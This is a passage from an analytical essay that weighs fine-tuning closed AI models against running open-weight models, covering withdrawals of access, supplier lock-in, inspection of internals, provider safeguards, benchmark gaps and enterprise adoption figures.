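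In the summer of 2026, OpenAI promised in *Deprecations* to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns required a faster timeline. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money and computing spent on a tuned model would be wasted. The developer can reuse the training examples on another model, but the new model needs testing from the beginning, which for a medical tool may cost far more than the training did.

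Access can also end without notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 returned 19 days after the order, on July 1.

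The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access, Fortune (2026) reported. But Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) pointed out. A hospital using Fable 5 without fine-tuning could have switched to Opus 4.8 within hours, but one that had tuned Fable 5 on its letters would have had no equivalent to switch to.

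None of the three designs would have prevented this. The full model stays on the provider's servers in offsite tuning, and most of it does in split fine-tuning. A TEE could be located in a British hospital, but the provider could have been legally required to stop releasing its key. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government on AI, similarly writes in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that hosting data and computing in France might help in negotiations with the US but wouldn't remove the risk of a "kill switch" on American services.

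Customers also can't easily judge how likely another withdrawal is. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the US government's new approach a de facto licensing system and notes that the government hasn't published the framework or said clearly which models it covers.

Open weights are safer in this respect, since nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded copy. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished framework states that it doesn't restrict open models after their release. But Axios adds that the US has other ways to act against Chinese models, which include most of the popular open models. A ban on business use would force a company to stop using a model even if the files stayed on its servers.

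### Freedom from one supplier

Three providers handle about 88% of the AI requests that US companies send to outside models in production, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Fitz Nowlan, who leads AI at SmartBear, told Kulp that open models also avoid the risk of depending on an AI company that might launch a competing product.

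Every way of fine-tuning a closed model ties the user more tightly to one supplier than prompting does. A hospital can send the same prompts to a competitor's model, but an adapter it has trained works only with the original provider's model, no matter who holds the file.

An adapter for an open model is also tied to its base model, but many companies can run that base model. Tinker is a hosted service, but it mostly tunes open models and lets users download the results, so they can usually move to another company. When DeepSeek raised its price for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, customers using its open models could also look for another company to run them.

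Users of open models also depend on other companies. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion in September for Hugging Face, the site where most companies find and download open models. A user who already has a copy of a model doesn't need the site, but future releases are less certain because a developer can decide to keep its next model closed.

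### Inspection of the model's internals

Researchers who study how models work often need to change them as well as query them. Chan and colleagues give the example of the "reversal curse", in which models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" often couldn't infer "B is A". A hosted service may be enough for an experiment like this if it accepts the data, but tracing the failure to particular layers requires access to activations or weights.

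With offsite tuning, a researcher can examine the emulator, but the missing or compressed layers may be the ones the researcher needs to study. Split fine-tuning exposes only the activations at the two points where the model is cut. A TEE could run an agreed program that measures the full model's internals and releases only the results. Outside evaluators have proposed this for safety tests, but each new question would need the provider's approval, which would slow exploratory research.

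The French council says restrictions on open models would endanger independent audits, among other things. Open weights let auditors examine a model without the developer's permission, but they don't show what data it was trained on. An auditor who wants to know whether a hospital's letters were in the pre-training data has to infer it from the model's behaviour.

### Freedom from the provider's rules

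Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows why legitimate users complain about safeguards. The model's filters had a deliberately wide safety margin, so they blocked many requests that Anthropic considered likely to be harmless. To return the model to service, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported way around its safeguards in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that this classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8.

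A margin like this in a medical filter could make the tool unreliable for a hospital that treats overdoses. Some providers let customers adjust the rules. According to WorkOS, Nova Forge customers can configure moderation policies but must then check the finished model's behaviour themselves.

Freedom from refusals is the one thing users want that a provider can't offer without giving up one of its own aims, which is to prevent misuse. Any control that lets the provider refuse harmful jobs may also block harmless ones by mistake. Split fine-tuning with well-hidden text comes closest to offering this freedom, but only because the provider can barely detect misuse. Open weights remove the technical limits altogether, although Gillin notes that some licences restrict how companies may use a model.

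### How good downloadable models are now

Open models are so close to the best closed ones that a privacy design can lower a closed model's quality only slightly before an open model performs as well. On September 1, 2026, the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The top four models were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average.

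If a design loses more quality than four months of progress adds, the user is better off tuning an open model directly. Offsite tuning could easily lose that much on difficult tasks, judging by its results on arithmetic and code. A TEE loses almost no quality, so it preserves whatever lead the closed model has.

Closed models had larger leads on some kinds of work. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model. A gap of that size means the higher-rated model should win about 63% of direct comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Discharge letters are much shorter, so the second result matters less to the hospital than the first.

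Most of these results come from the companies that made the models, and Mozilla has an interest in presenting open models favourably. The comparison is also three months old. By early November, Databricks was tracking GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both newer than the closed models in Mozilla's ranking.

A typical hospital can't run the best open model. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best for a single GPU scored 23 points below. The Lausanne hospital's server is closer to the single-GPU case. In practice, such a hospital must therefore choose between a small open model on its own machine, a large open model on someone else's machine, and a closed model behind one of the designs described here.

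### What companies use in practice

The use of open models grew quickly in 2026, but estimates of their share vary widely:

| Source | What it counts | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel, cited by Gillin | Tokens through its gateway | 7% in December 2025, 56% in August 2026 |
| Databricks, cited by Blake | Tokens through its gateway | 7.3% in July 2026, 30.9% in November |
| Menlo Ventures | Business usage | 11% in 2025, 19% in 2026 |
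| Menlo Ventures | Business spending | 4% in 2026 |

(Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports the Databricks figures. The others are in Gillin's article and Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026).)

A gateway is a service that passes requests on to many models, and each gateway has its own mix of customers. Databricks counts traffic from thousands of companies, but all of them chose its gateway. Measuring use by tokens also gives more weight to cheap models that do large amounts of routine work, while measuring it by spending gives more weight to expensive ones. If Menlo Ventures counts usage in tokens and both of its 2026 figures cover the same traffic, closed models cost on average more than five times as much per token. The firm concludes that "money follows capability", though it has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, a gateway that carries many open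 models.

Much of this traffic probably involves no downloading. A company that reaches an open model through a gateway usually sends its data to someone else's servers, as it would with a closed model. The figures are therefore good evidence that companies want cheaper models and a choice of suppliers, but weak evidence that they want to hold the weights.

Developers also find open models harder to put into service. In SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% of developers who add AI to their applications use open models and 71% use closed ones. Only 51% of those using open models run them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. At large companies, the figures are 57% for open models and 73% for closed ones. Developers more often blame deployment, maintenance and infrastructure, which a hosted service handles for its customers, and few blame the models' performance.

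These surveys and traffic counts distinguish only between open and closed models, so they don't measure how many organisations use offsite, split or TEE fine-tuning. The products on sale give a rough indication of use. Several companies sell TEE fine-tuning, mainly for models whose weights the customer can already obtain, while the evidence for offsite and split fine-tuning of language models comes from research experiments. Hosted services are much more established, since they have named customers with working products.

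### Results or control

Matt Garman, the head of AWS, makes the case for services. At the launch of Nova Forge, he told customers "Your data is unique" and said it sets a company apart from its competitors, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Nova Forge, Nova 2 Omni*. On this view, a customer needs a model that has learned from its data, and having the weights adds little. Scott Likens, PwC's chief AI engineer, offers some support for this. He told Kulp in August 2026 that open models were among the main topics with clients, but that clients weren't yet using them at scale.

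Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, thinks the main benefit of open weights is control. In 2025 he warned that American companies would be "having the keys" to the models others depend on. He said of the ability to turn a model on or off, "You don't want to leave it to another country," a remark The Next Web recalled after the June withdrawal. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues that what matters now is who can shape, audit and improve the models, and Mozilla urges companies to be "owners, not renters".

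AWS addresses the worry about ownership by promising that custom models stay in the customer's account. The French council's argument about local hosting still applies, since an American order can reach an account with an American company. Mozilla says open models are harder to run because tools are missing, which investment can fix. SlashData's results fit this explanation, because large companies don't do much better with open models than small companies do, despite having more money and staff.

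The Decoder reports that OpenAI told the New York Times that open and closed models both have a role, and that the progress of Chinese open models is a reason for a national framework rather than an argument against openness. Half of the developers in SlashData's survey use both kinds.

These views closely match the commercial interests of the companies that hold them. Mistral sells open-weight models and AWS sells hosting. In July, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict downloadable models too early, and none of them sells access to a leading closed model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. These interests are a reason to give the surveys and the events of 2026 more weight than the statements, though they don't make either argument wrong.

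The surveys support Garman's view for the average customer, who cares most about cost and privacy and often prefers that someone else run the model. The events support Mensch's view for anyone who can't tolerate an interruption. A hospital could use a closed model through a service and also tune a small open model on the same letters, probably for less than $100 in computing. The open model's summaries might be worse, but doctors would still have them if the service became unavailable.
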